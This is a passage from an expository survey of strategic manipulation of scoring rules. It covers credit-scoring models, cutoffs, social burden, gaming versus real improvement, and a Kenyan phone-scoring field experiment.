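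Competition makes the temptation stronger because, as Frankel and Kartik point out, a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks. A market may therefore produce the refitted rule. They suggest that a government could intervene to flatten the rule. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* describes a different kind of commitment, in which a lender limits how much of a borrower's digital profile it uses, even if more data would cost nothing. Disclosure rules help because borrowers have a reason to game less only if they can see that the lender is keeping to its limit.

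In the running example, replacing the clean-data slope with the refitted one cuts the added error by a quarter, and then switching to the committed slope cuts it by another 6%. An evaluator that cannot commit to a slope therefore loses little, at least when half the agents cannot game and the rest face quadratic costs.

### One cutoff for agents with different reach

Now suppose the evaluator publishes a cutoff s. Half the agents have a reach of 2, and the other half have none. Agents who can game get in if their true feature is above s − 2, and the others get in if it is above s.

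For any cutoff s between 6 and 8, the evaluator wrongly accepts agents who can game and whose true features lie between s − 2 and 6. It also wrongly rejects agents who cannot game and whose true features lie between 6 and s. Within each one-unit range of the true feature, agents who can game make up 5% of the whole population, and agents who cannot make up another 5%. The wrongly accepted agents are therefore 5% × (8 − s) of the population and the wrongly rejected agents are 5% × (s − 6), which add up to 10% for every cutoff in this range.

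| Published cutoff | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 6 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 7 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 8 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Refitting moves the cutoff from 6 to about 7, as it did when everyone could game, but here the error stays at 10%. The error is the same at both cutoffs only because the two halves are equally large and evenly spread. The best cutoff would be the naive one, 6, if 30% of agents could game, and 8 if 70% could, with an error of 6% in each case. An evaluator that raised the cutoff by the average reach would make more errors in both cases.

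Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, show that this is a general problem for an evaluator that must apply one rule to two groups with different costs of gaming. Hardt and colleagues' near-perfect correction for separable costs no longer works, even if the evaluator knows both groups' costs and both groups need the same true feature to qualify. The evaluator accepts some unqualified members of the group that can game more easily and rejects some qualified members of the other, which raises questions of fairness as well as accuracy.

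Agents can also differ in how much they want to be accepted, which affects their reach in the same way as a difference in cost. Some may want to be rejected. Sundaram and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 testing rules early in the pandemic, when people who could work from home wanted a test and some lower-paid workers avoided one for fear of losing income. The paper's guarantee about how many records an evaluator needs allows for such differences. But it only guarantees a rule close to the best possible one, and in the running example the best cutoff still misclassifies 10% of agents.

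An evaluator can sometimes infer from displayed features how many agents game, but not which ones. Under a cutoff of 6, the range between 4 and 6 is now half empty instead of completely empty, so the evaluator can infer that about half the agents there moved. It learns less about how agents would respond to other rules. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) allows every agent its own set of possible changes and notes that an evaluator that sees an agent's response to one rule cannot observe what the agent would have done under another. If the evaluator doesn't know these sets, it cannot calculate an equilibrium in advance and has to learn from agents' responses.

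A lottery can do better than any cutoff. Frankel and Kartik cite a 2019 argument by Braverman and Garg that random decisions can improve accuracy and reduce the costs of gaming. In the running example, suppose the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at a displayed value of 5 to 1 at a displayed value of 7. Raising the displayed value by one unit in this range costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of acceptance by a half, which is worth 1. Agents therefore gain nothing by gaming, and if they don't game, the evaluator sees everyone's true feature. It wrongly accepts a quarter of the agents between 5 and 6 and wrongly rejects a quarter of those between 6 and 7, for a total error of 5%.

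The lottery halves the error because it weakens the incentive to game, which is also why a flatter slope helps a numerical score. Both reduce precision somewhat. When all agents have a reach of 2, the lottery is worse than a cutoff of 8, which makes no errors.

### How far the claim holds

Differences in how much agents inflate a feature are sometimes harmless. If the cost of gaming depends on the percentage change in the feature, agents with higher true features inflate them by more, but lowering the slope still corrects every score. This works because the true feature determines the amount of inflation, so agents with different true features still display different values.

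Equal ability to game also doesn't guarantee a full correction. In the earlier example of a program for people in a middle band, all agents could game equally well, yet even the best rule misclassified 20% of them. Frankel and Kartik describe a standard condition under which gaming loses no information, namely that agents who deserve a higher score find it easier to display a higher value. The middle-band example violates this condition because agents above the band can easily display the same values as the qualified agents.

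More accurately, gaming does lasting damage when agents who deserve different treatment end up looking the same. Hidden differences in the ability to game are a common cause, but not the only one.

### A credit score for a yes-or-no outcome

The running example's regression predicts a number, but many scores predict whether something will happen. Gamba and Hennessy extend the econometric approach to loans that borrowers either repay or default on. The lender sets an interest rate instead of accepting or rejecting the borrower, so there is no cutoff for borrowers to bunch at.

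In their model, a borrower with true feature x repays with probability F(a + bx). The function F may be linear, or it may be one of two standard curves, logit and probit, that keep the probability between 0 and 1. The lender estimates a and b from clean data on earlier borrowers. It then publishes an intercept and slope, and uses them to calculate each new borrower's repayment probability, p, from the displayed feature. On a loan of 1, the lender recovers l if the borrower defaults, and it charges just enough interest to earn the risk-free rate r on average:

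interest rate = l + (1 + r − l)/p − 1.

In the paper's numerical examples, r is 0 and l is 0.5, so the interest rate is 0.5/p − 0.5. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.55 saves a borrower 9.1 percentage points of interest, while raising it from 0.95 to 1 saves only 2.6, so riskier borrowers have more reason to game the score. Lowering the published intercept also increases the reward for gaming, because it makes every borrower look riskier. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the intercept does not affect that reward.

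Gamba and Hennessy prove that gaming is harmless if the true feature has no predictive power (b = 0), because a regression on gamed data then gives the same intercept and a slope of zero. If the feature does have predictive power, the refitted rule must have a lower intercept, a lower slope, or both. The refitted rule never drops the feature entirely, because borrowers would then stop gaming, the feature would become informative again, and the next regression would include it.

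### Why error need not rise with the slope

In one version of the model, gaming is all or nothing: a borrower either raises the feature by a fixed amount or leaves it alone. Each borrower has a private cost of doing so and games if the saving in interest is at least as large. For the linear model, Gamba and Hennessy set the fixed amount to 0.2 and spread the costs evenly between 0 and 0.03. The true feature runs from 0 to 1.8, the clean-data intercept is 0.5, and they try slopes up to 0.25. Putting these figures into the interest-rate formula gives the share of borrowers who game when the lender publishes the clean-data rule:

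| Clean-data slope | Riskiest borrowers (x = 0) | Safest borrowers (x = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% | 47% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 88% |

At a slope of 0.05, a lender who sees a displayed feature of 1 cannot tell whether the borrower gamed. At 0.25, almost every borrower has gamed, so the lender can subtract 0.2 from the displayed feature and rarely be wrong. A steeper slope therefore makes the lender's mistakes larger but less frequent. According to the paper's formulas, the error that remains after refitting peaks at a slope of about 0.08 and has roughly halved by 0.2.

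When everybody games, the lender predicts as accurately as if gaming were impossible. If the clean-data rule has intercept a and slope b, and everyone adds δ to their feature, the lender publishes an intercept of a − bδ and keeps the slope. For this to be an equilibrium, even the safest borrower with the highest gaming cost must find gaming worthwhile under the new rule. The numerical example for the logit model uses a = 0, δ = 0.2, true features from 0 to 1 and costs of up to 0.0335. In that example, the condition holds when the clean-data slope is above about 0.55, and with a slope of 1 the lender publishes −0.2 + x. If everyone already games under the clean-data rule, the lender reaches this solution with a single refit.

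### Why a committed slope can be steeper

Error comes from borrowers behaving differently from one another, so a lender that can commit tries to make them behave alike. Its slope is therefore flatter than the clean-data slope when the feature is a weak predictor and few borrowers game, but can be steeper when the feature is a strong predictor and most borrowers already game.

The running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose every agent can raise its feature by exactly 2 or not at all, at a private cost spread evenly between 0 and 1.1. Gaming raises the score by twice the slope, so at the clean-data slope of 0.5 it earns 1 point and 91% of agents do it. If the evaluator raises the slope to 0.55, gaming earns 1.1 and everyone does it. The evaluator gives up a little fit, 8.33 × 0.05² = 0.021, but unequal gaming disappears. The table compares this case with the earlier one, with the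 intercept corrected throughout:

| Rule | Half cannot game; quadratic costs for the rest | All-or-nothing push; costs from 0 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-data slope | Slope 0.5, added error 0.25 | Slope 0.5, added error 0.083 |
| Refitted | Slope 0.455, added error 0.188 | Slope 0.472, added error 0.115 |
| Committed | Slope 0.426, added error 0.177 | Slope 0.55, added error 0.021 |

In the all-or-nothing case, refitting makes the score less accurate than keeping the clean-data slope. Unequal gaming adds noise to the data, so each regression gives a lower slope. More agents then choose not to game, which makes their behavior less uniform. The committed rule removes three quarters of the error that the clean-data slope leaves.

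Frankel and Kartik's result does not apply here because their agents have no upper limit on how far they push. In their model, a steeper slope makes agents with high ability push further, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. In the all-or-nothing case, nobody can push by more than 2 and everyone will do so for a large enough reward, so a steeper slope closes the gap. Before steepening a slope, an evaluator would need evidence that gaming has a limit and that nearly everyone can reach it. If some agents cannot game at all, a steeper slope will never make them behave like the others.

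### Quadratic costs and nearly identical rules

The refitted and committed rules nearly coincide in the other version of Gamba and Hennessy's model, where borrowers choose how far to push and the cost of pushing is quadratic. This is probably because Gamba and Hennessy give every borrower the same cost, c = 1, in their calculations, although the model allows costs to vary. Borrowers still push by different amounts, because riskier ones save more interest. In the linear model with a slope of 0.25, a borrower with a true feature of 0 pushes by about 0.36 and one at 1.8 by about 0.13. But the borrowers stay in the same order, and each displayed value corresponds to only one true value. Very little information is lost, so the lender has little reason to discourage gaming by flattening the slope. In the running example, where half the agents have quadratic costs and the rest cannot game, the refitted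 and committed slopes do differ, at 0.455 and 0.426.

The same pattern of pushes makes the refitted slope steeper than the clean-data slope. It compresses true features between 0 and 1.8 into displayed values between about 0.36 and 1.93, so each displayed unit corresponds to a larger difference in repayment. A regression on data gamed in response to the clean-data rule gives a slope roughly 15% higher and a lower intercept.

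In this version, when the feature is a strong predictor, the first regression on gamed data is still far from the rule that repeated refitting settles on. Lowering the intercept probably contributes to this gap, since it gives borrowers more reason to game. Under all-or-nothing gaming, the first regression is already close to that rule.

### How large the predicted losses are

The losses in Gamba and Hennessy's calculations are tiny. In the linear model, the mean squared error without gaming is around 0.2, because nobody can predict exactly who will default. Gaming adds at most about 0.00004 to this error when it is all-or-nothing, and at most about 0.00001 under quadratic costs. In the logit model, the average log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well predicted probabilities match outcomes, falls by less than 0.0001 with all-or-nothing gaming and by less than 0.000002 with quadratic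 costs.

These figures measure the error that remains after the lender re-estimates its rule. A naive lender's error is much larger. At a slope of 0.25, adding 0.2 to the feature raises the estimated repayment probability by 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to the squared error for every borrower who games. The lender then scores a borrower whose true probability is 0.70 at 0.75 and charges 16.7% interest instead of 21.4%. It expects to break even on such loans but loses 3.3% of the amount lent.

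The losses also look small because the feature explains little of the variation in repayment. At a slope of 0.08, a lender using the true feature would have a squared error only 0.0017 lower than one who gave everyone the same probability. Gaming removes about 2% of that improvement. In the running example with half the agents unable to game, the committed rule loses about 8.5% of the corresponding improvement.

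Gamba and Hennessy chose their numbers to compare versions of the model, not to match actual borrowers. Their results are useful for seeing when errors rise or fall, but not for estimating how much gaming degrades real credit scores. They leave empirical tests to future work.

### A revised version

The account above follows the February 2024 version. The Northern Finance Association has posted the abstract of what appears to be a later version, probably for its September 2024 conference. This version considers only quadratic costs and allows borrowers to differ in how sensitive they are to interest rates. It drops all-or-nothing gaming and the finding that a lender might benefit from encouraging gaming. A lender that can commit raises the intercept slightly and lowers the slope to discourage gaming, in line with Frankel and Kartik's result. Repeated refitting converges if gaming is costly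 enough. The CV that Hennessy (2026) posted in July lists neither version among published or forthcoming papers.

The revised model also explains why the slope moved in different directions in the earlier examples. Riskier borrowers shift their displayed values further, which narrows the range of those values and raises the refitted slope. Differences in borrowers' sensitivity add noise, which lowers the slope. The refitted slope therefore rises unless sensitivity varies enough for the noise to outweigh the narrowing.

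Percentage costs lower the slope even when all agents are alike, so a falling slope does not prove that agents differ in their ability to game. The scatter of outcomes around the refitted line is a better guide. In the running example, with percentage costs and identical agents, the refitted line predicts as well as the original line did on clean data. When half the agents cannot game, the refitted line's squared error is 0.188 higher, and further refitting will not remove this extra error.

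## Deciding what counts as a loss

Two evaluators can publish the same rule and face the same gaming but suffer different amounts of damage, because they use the score for different purposes. They may also disagree about whether to count what agents spend on gaming as a loss, and whether a change in a feature is gaming.

### Wrong numbers and wrong decisions

Suppose lenders reward every point of the score 2 + 0.5x in the running example, so all agents raise x by 2 and every score rises by 1. Squared error rises by 1, almost half the 2.08 that an evaluator would add by ignoring the feature and giving everyone the average score. A college that uses the same score to admit the top 40% makes no mistakes, because gaming leaves the order unchanged. But a licensing board with a passing score of 5 passes everyone whose true feature is above 4, and gets 20% of its decisions wrong.

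A correction can also reduce squared error without reducing the number of wrong decisions. When half the agents cannot game, lowering the intercept from 2 to 1.5 cuts the added squared error from 0.5 to 0.25. The licensing board still gets 10% of its decisions wrong, because the correction replaces some wrong passes with wrong failures.

A government that pays insurers in proportion to a risk score may care mainly about its total bill, which depends on how much the scores are inflated on average. The same correction fully corrects that total. The government still pays some insurers too much and others too little, but these errors cancel.

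Some wrong decisions may be worse than others. Hu and colleagues let the evaluator give different weights to accepting an unqualified agent and rejecting a qualified one. The weights matter when half the agents have a reach of 2 and the rest cannot game, because every cutoff from 6 to 8 then gives the same 10% error. The evaluator should choose 8 if wrong acceptances are worse and 6 if wrong rejections are worse.

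### Who counts the cost of gaming

When everyone can game and the evaluator lowers the intercept to 1, agents get the scores they would have had if nobody had gamed, but each of them has spent 0.5. An evaluator who looks only at prediction error has no reason to change anything. Hennessy and Goodhart compare this evaluator with a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who minimizes

(weight on error) × squared error + (weight on cost) × agents' manipulation costs.

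Hennessy and Goodhart prove that if the planner and the evaluator both use Ridge regression, the planner chooses a heavier penalty on the coefficients. Raising the penalty slightly above the evaluator's choice barely affects prediction error, because the error is at its minimum there, but it already reduces what agents spend on gaming the score.

In the running example, a slope of β costs each agent 2β². An evaluator with plenty of clean data has no overfitting to correct and keeps the slope at 0.5. A planner who gives error and cost equal weight minimizes

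8.33(0.5 − β)² + 2β²,

which gives a slope of about 0.40. This adds 0.08 to the squared error but cuts spending from 0.5 to 0.33 per agent. The second term is itself a Ridge penalty, so counting agents' costs amounts to penalizing the slope. The difficulty is choosing the weights, since no formula determines how much prediction error is worth a given amount of someone else's effort.

Averaging several models can also reduce spending. Statisticians often fit a model to different random samples of the same data, or fit different kinds of model, and average the predictions to make them steadier. With linear models, this is the same as averaging the coefficients. Suppose one model has slopes of (1, 0) on two features and another has (0, 1), costs are quadratic, and c is 0.25 for both features:

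| Published slopes | Push on each feature | Cost per agent | Goodhart bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 and 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Average: (0.5, 0.5) | 2 and 2 | 1 | 2 |

Averaging two models can halve the cost of gaming because cost rises with the square of how far agents push a feature, so two small pushes cost less than one large one. Hennessy and Goodhart show that when two models would cost agents the same amount, averaging them saves an amount proportional to the squared distance between their slopes. The saving reaches half the cost when the models use entirely different features. Lasso often produces such models when data are sparse, but Ridge almost never does.

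The size of the saving depends on the cost function. With γ = 3, averaging these two models saves 29% instead of 50%. If a single effort raises both features, averaging may save nothing, because agents no longer divide their effort between separate tasks.

### The burden on qualified agents

*Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) notes that most work on strategic learning still aims for accuracy rather than welfare. In an early exception, *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), Milli, Miller and colleagues define the social burden of a rule as the average cost qualified agents would have to incur to be sure of acceptance. They prove that if costs rise with the chance of being qualified, any cutoff that is more accurate than the naive one also imposes a higher social burden.

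The running example has this trade-off. As before, each unit of push costs 1 and acceptance is worth 2:

| Published cutoff | Wrong decisions | Social burden | Average spending, all agents | Average payoff, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 10% | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Total spending is the same at every cutoff, so a planner who only added up the costs would not object to a cutoff of 8, but one who cared about the burden on qualified agents would. The average payoff falls because fewer unqualified agents get in. Milli and colleagues leave unqualified agents out of their main measure, partly because being accepted can hurt them, as when someone takes out a loan and defaults.

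An evaluator can choose a cutoff between these extremes. Suppose it loses L from each wrong acceptance and weighs qualified agents' costs equally with its own losses. Raising the cutoff slightly keeps out a few more unqualified agents but raises costs for every qualified agent who already incurs them. The two effects balance at a cutoff of 6 + L, up to a maximum of 8. If L is 1, the best cutoff is 7. Eliminating all errors is best only if L is at least 2.

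This is also a reason to prefer refitting, which stops at a cutoff of about 7 and so imposes a quarter of the social burden of the committed cutoff of 8. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that refitted cutoffs never impose a higher burden than the committed one.

### Unequal burdens and subsidies that backfire

A higher cutoff also widens the gap in social burden between groups. If two groups have the same true features but one group's cost of changing them is κ times the other's, the gap is (κ − 1) times the burden on the lower-cost group. In the running example with κ = 2, the gap is 0.125 at a cutoff of 7 and 0.5 at a cutoff of 8.

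Groups can also start from different scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. They assumed a constant cost per point and found that the gap in burden grew steadily as the lending threshold rose. The difference in scores is observed, but the size of the gap in burden depends on the assumed cost.

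Helping the group with higher costs seems like an obvious remedy, but Hu and colleagues show that it can leave both groups worse off. Suppose half the agents in the running example pay 1 per unit of push and the other half pay 2. Their reaches are 2 and 1, and every cutoff from 7 to 8 gives a 5% error. An evaluator who slightly prefers to avoid wrong rejections chooses 7. If it then pays half the costs of the second group, everyone has a reach of 2, and a cutoff of 8 removes all errors. Here is what happens to agents in the subsidized group:

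| True x | Cost before, cutoff of 7 | Cost after, cutoff of 8 with subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 7.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the evaluator benefits. Most qualified agents below 8 in the subsidized group spend more, and the unsubsidized group loses too because it faces the higher cutoff without help.

Hu and colleagues' own example does not depend on a tie between cutoffs. True features run from 0 to 1. After weighing the cost of the subsidy against its errors, the evaluator chooses to pay 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the cutoff from 0.398 to 0.546. Its error rate falls from 6.4% to 2.4%, but it now rejects some qualified members of that group. A member with a true feature of 0.35 is still accepted, but pays 0.99 instead of 0.47 for an acceptance worth 1.

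The harm comes from the higher cutoff, so an evaluator who wants to help the group should offer the subsidy without raising the cutoff. Hu and colleagues also construct cases in which both groups and the evaluator would prefer a world where nobody could change their features.

### Gaming or improvement

Hennessy and Goodhart's model and the standard model of strategic classification both assume that pushing a feature doesn't change the true outcome. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) identifies this as a key assumption of the standard model. But a borrower who pays down debt to raise a credit score may become more likely to repay. Pushing a feature can also lower the true outcome, which matters when AI training optimizes a score.

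Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement as the average change that agents' responses cause in the true outcome. They use the example of a software company that favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, publishing the rule improves the applicants. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise applicants' scores without making them better engineers.

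Clean data can look the same in both cases. In the running example, outcomes rise by 0.5 for each unit of x, but this does not reveal what happens when an agent changes x. Suppose a share r of the effect is real, so that pushing x up by 1 raises the true outcome by 0.5r. The right formula then depends on r:

| Share of the effect that is real | Average outcome after a push of 2 | Correct intercept, slope of 0.5 | Planner's slope |
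|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Half | 5 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| All | 5.5 | 2 | 0.50 |

If the whole effect is real, the naive formula is already correct, and lowering the intercept to 1 would underrate everyone by one point. The last column assumes that the planner values a point of true outcome as much as a point of cost. The planner wants a flatter slope than the evaluator when pushing is pure gaming, but they agree on 0.5 when the whole effect is real, because the agents' spending then improves the true outcome.

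Refitting finds the right intercept without anyone having to know r, because it uses the outcomes that follow the push. A calculation based only on clean data and manipulation costs cannot do this.

In yes-or-no decisions, an evaluator who looks only at accuracy may have no reason to prefer the rule that improves more people. Suppose that agents who raise x to 6 really do become qualified. Any cutoff from 6 to 8 then produces no errors, because everyone who gets in is qualified and everyone left out is not. But 60% of agents end up qualified at a cutoff of 6 and only 40% at a cutoff of 8.

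When qualification is a matter of chance, accuracy may favor a stricter rule. Agents who move to the naive cutoff stop where they have only an even chance of success, and a higher cutoff makes them move further. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves that with one feature, the most accurate cutoff lies between the naive one and the one that fully corrects for gaming. It also proves that if changes in features are real, the fully corrected rule is at least as accurate as the naive one. An evaluator who cannot tell gaming from improvement therefore has a reason to correct for gaming, but may give up some improvement by doing so.

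The same paper tests this with simulated responses to rules fitted to real data. On a census dataset about income, a standard classifier trained without accounting for responses had an error of 40.6%. Accounting for gaming alone reduced the error to 19.5%, and accounting for improvement as well reduced it to 6.4%. The last method led 2,310 simulated people to improve, compared with 725 under the gaming-only method. But on law school data, the gaming-only method had an error of 30%, against 5% for the standard classifier. The theorem compares the best possible rules, which a training method may not find.

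### Rewarding the right effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a score can make people choose useful effort over gaming. In their classroom example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. Each unit of effort spent studying raises both marks by 2. A unit spent cheating on the test raises only the test mark, by 3, and a unit spent copying homework raises only the homework mark, also by 3.

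Cheating or copying raises a single mark more than studying does, but the teacher can still get students to study. If both marks count equally, a unit of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If marks rise in proportion to effort, studying adds the most points as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counts for 80%, cheating adds 2.4 points, more than studying does, so students cheat.

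If test marks predict later success much better than homework does, a regression fitted to clean data may give the test 80% of the weight, or drop the homework entirely. But the homework is still worth keeping because it makes studying more rewarding than cheating.

Sometimes no choice of weights will make students study. If studying raised each mark by only 1, it would add 1 point to the grade, while the better of cheating and copying would add at least 1.5 whatever the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule that rewards higher marks will make students study if they could replace useful effort with a smaller amount of other effort and do at least as well on every feature. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum is enough. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this approach to pass-or-fail rules, more general costs and agents who do not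 fully understand the rule.

The teacher in this example knows what each kind of effort does. Miller and colleagues prove that an evaluator needs this kind of knowledge to find rules that produce improvement, because any general method for finding them could also be used to work out which variables cause which. Observational data is usually not enough to determine this, so the evaluator needs experiments or outside knowledge.

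A scoring rule does not have to use only features that cause the outcome, and restricting it to them is not always best. A test mark does not cause knowledge, but a test that is hard to cheat on gives students a reason to learn. Miller and colleagues give a formal example in which a rule uses only a non-causal feature and still produces improvement, because changing the cause as well takes agents less effort than changing the feature alone.

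Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, work out when causal features have an advantage. They consider a lender who can observe income, which affects repayment, and education, which may predict repayment only because both reflect family background. If borrowers can raise their income enough to repay whatever their background, a strict rule based on income alone can eliminate errors, and it stays accurate if borrowers later become willing to make more effort. If background always leaves some uncertainty, ignoring education discards useful information, but the loss from an income-only rule stays bounded, while a rule that also uses education can become arbitrarily inaccurate as borrowers game it.

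Góis and colleagues also qualify the conclusion that greater accuracy hurts agents. In their model, agents lose in the short run when an evaluator starts to anticipate their responses, but they may gain in the long run if wrongful acceptance eventually hurts them, as when a borrower loses a home or a student fails a course. In the version of the running example where agents cannot improve, raising the cutoff from 6 to 8 benefits them on average only if the eventual harm from a wrongful acceptance exceeds 2, the full value of getting in. When agents can improve, a smaller harm can be enough, because some who would have gamed the old rule become qualified under the new one.

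### Finding the loss that applies

An evaluator can start by imagining that every score rises by one point and asking what would change:

| What would change | Loss to forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because only the order matters | Wrong decisions caused by unequal gaming |
| More agents would pass a fixed mark | Share of wrong decisions, with separate prices for wrong acceptances and rejections |
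| The total bill would rise | Average inflation, which is the Goodhart bias under a naive rule |
| Each agent would get the wrong price or treatment | Squared error |

The evaluator's purpose determines the loss, but predicting how agents will respond requires knowing what they want. The licensing board uses a pass mark, so its loss should count wrong pass-or-fail decisions. If agents try to gain every point they can because lenders reward each one, the board should use the regression model to predict how much they will raise their scores before counting those decisions.

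Next, the evaluator should decide whether it would accept a slightly less accurate rule if agents spent less. A private lender may not, but a public agency that serves the people it scores probably should. An evaluator that would accept such a rule needs to add agents' costs to the loss and decide whether to count everyone's costs or only those of qualified agents.

Finally, the evaluator needs to know how much of the change in scores is real improvement. If the average score rises by 1 after publication and the average outcome rises by 0.25, about a quarter of the increase is real, provided nothing else has changed. The evaluator can estimate this much more reliably by first publishing the rule to a randomly chosen group and comparing its later outcomes with everyone else's.

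## Checking the predictions against how people behave

Björkegren and colleagues tested the regression approach in Kenya by disclosing scoring rules to some people but not others. As far as they know, nobody had previously designed a rule to withstand gaming, put it into use and measured how well it worked. Evidence on cutoffs comes from government records in Colombia, where officials moved other people's scores across a known line, and in New York, where teachers did the same.

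### The phone experiment in Kenya

Around the time of the experiment, 27% of Kenyan adults had a small loan outstanding from an app that chooses borrowers by how they use their phones. People try to game these apps. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day.

The researchers built a similar app, called Smart Sensing, and recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi to install it. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income.

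In some weeks participants earned nothing extra by changing their behavior, which gave the researchers data on how they behaved without an incentive. In other weeks the app paid them for a single behavior at a randomly drawn rate, so the researchers could attribute differences in behavior to the payments. One offer was 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few offers deducted money instead.

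They then estimated what it cost people to change each feature, assuming quadratic costs. Under that assumption, people change a feature by the payment per unit divided by c:

| Feature (weekly) | Estimated c | Predicted increase for a payment of 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
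| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | Almost 0 |

Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. Simple counts were easier to change than measures of how much someone's behavior varied from day to day. Some of these estimates are rough. In a direct comparison of payment rates, people sent 25 more texts for each additional cent paid, with a standard error of 16.

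People also differed in how easily they could game the score. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average, but this difference in skills left most of the variation unexplained. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as a person at the 10th.

Björkegren and colleagues also used the random payments to check the assumption of quadratic costs. Their online appendix, dated August 2026, shows that behavior changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as that assumption implies. People responded less to deductions than to rewards, although few of them faced deductions. The features that were easiest to change also showed the largest differences between people. Putting less weight on these features therefore reduces both the average inflation and the unevenness that an intercept cannot correct.

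The experiment revealed less about how features interact. Paying people for missed incoming calls raised the number of texts they sent, perhaps because they texted friends to ask for a call. But 94.5% of such cross-effects were statistically insignificant, and the final model leaves them all out.

### What disclosure cost

In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Each offer used either a naive Lasso rule or a committed rule based on the measured costs. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula, which used at most three features, and a calculator that showed what they would earn by changing each feature.

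The naive rule for income added 0.625 shillings for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The committed rule still added 0.542 for each call made, but it subtracted only 0.107 for each text sent and ignored texts received. It also subtracted 0.121 for each evening text, a count that is somewhat harder to manipulate.

The researchers compared what the rule paid each person with what it should have paid, given the person's actual income or other characteristic. The table gives the root mean squared error, in dollars, across all the characteristics they targeted:

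| | Naive rule | Committed rule |
|---|---|---|
| On clean data | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Forecast after disclosure | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Measured, rule not disclosed | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Measured, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the naive rule raised its error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. The disclosed committed rule had an error 9.3% above that of the undisclosed naive rule, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Disclosing the committed rule raised its own error by about 11%. In squared error, the 23% and 9.3% increases are roughly 51% and 19%.

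Once both rules were public, the committed rule's error was 11% lower than the naive rule's, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

The gap might be smaller for other scores. The researchers favored target characteristics for which the naive and committed rules differed, which they acknowledge tends to select scores that are sensitive to gaming. The scores were also weak to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence test results.

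One check in the appendix casts doubt on the 23% figure. Some participants had earlier been paid to change the same features that a rule used, which might have taught them how to game it. When these people were excluded, the committed rule still had 12% less error than the naive rule after disclosure. But the naive rule's error was $5.12 when undisclosed, with a standard error of $0.45, and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure no longer appeared to do harm. The evidence that anticipating gaming reduces error is therefore stronger than the evidence that disclosure increases it.

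### How good the forecasts were

The model predicted that a disclosed committed rule would have 9.8% more error than the naive rule had on clean data, and the measured increase was 9.3%. For a disclosed naive rule, it predicted an increase of 112%, almost five times the measured increase. An evaluator using the model to predict how much publication would increase an existing score's error would therefore have greatly overestimated the effect.

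Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding formulas that are prone to gaming, and that it may not need precise cost estimates to do so. Their model leaves out the 1,000-shilling limit on what a person could earn, which may explain part of the forecast error. Beyond that limit, people gained nothing by pushing a feature further.

When the researchers removed the unexplained differences between people from the model, it ranked the disclosed rules by error no better than a model with no gaming. This counts against the simplest version of Hennessy and Goodhart's model, in which everyone faces the same known cost of gaming, and supports Frankel and Kartik's emphasis on heterogeneity. The evidence is not entirely independent, because the researchers chose how much heterogeneity to include. Assuming far too much made the rankings worse than ignoring gaming altogether.

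The experiment supports a model of numerical scores with quadratic costs and heterogeneity. It does not test strategic classification, because payments rose smoothly with the score and participants had no cutoff to cross. The digital lenders that the app imitated do use cutoffs to approve loans.

### Cheaper substitutes for an experiment

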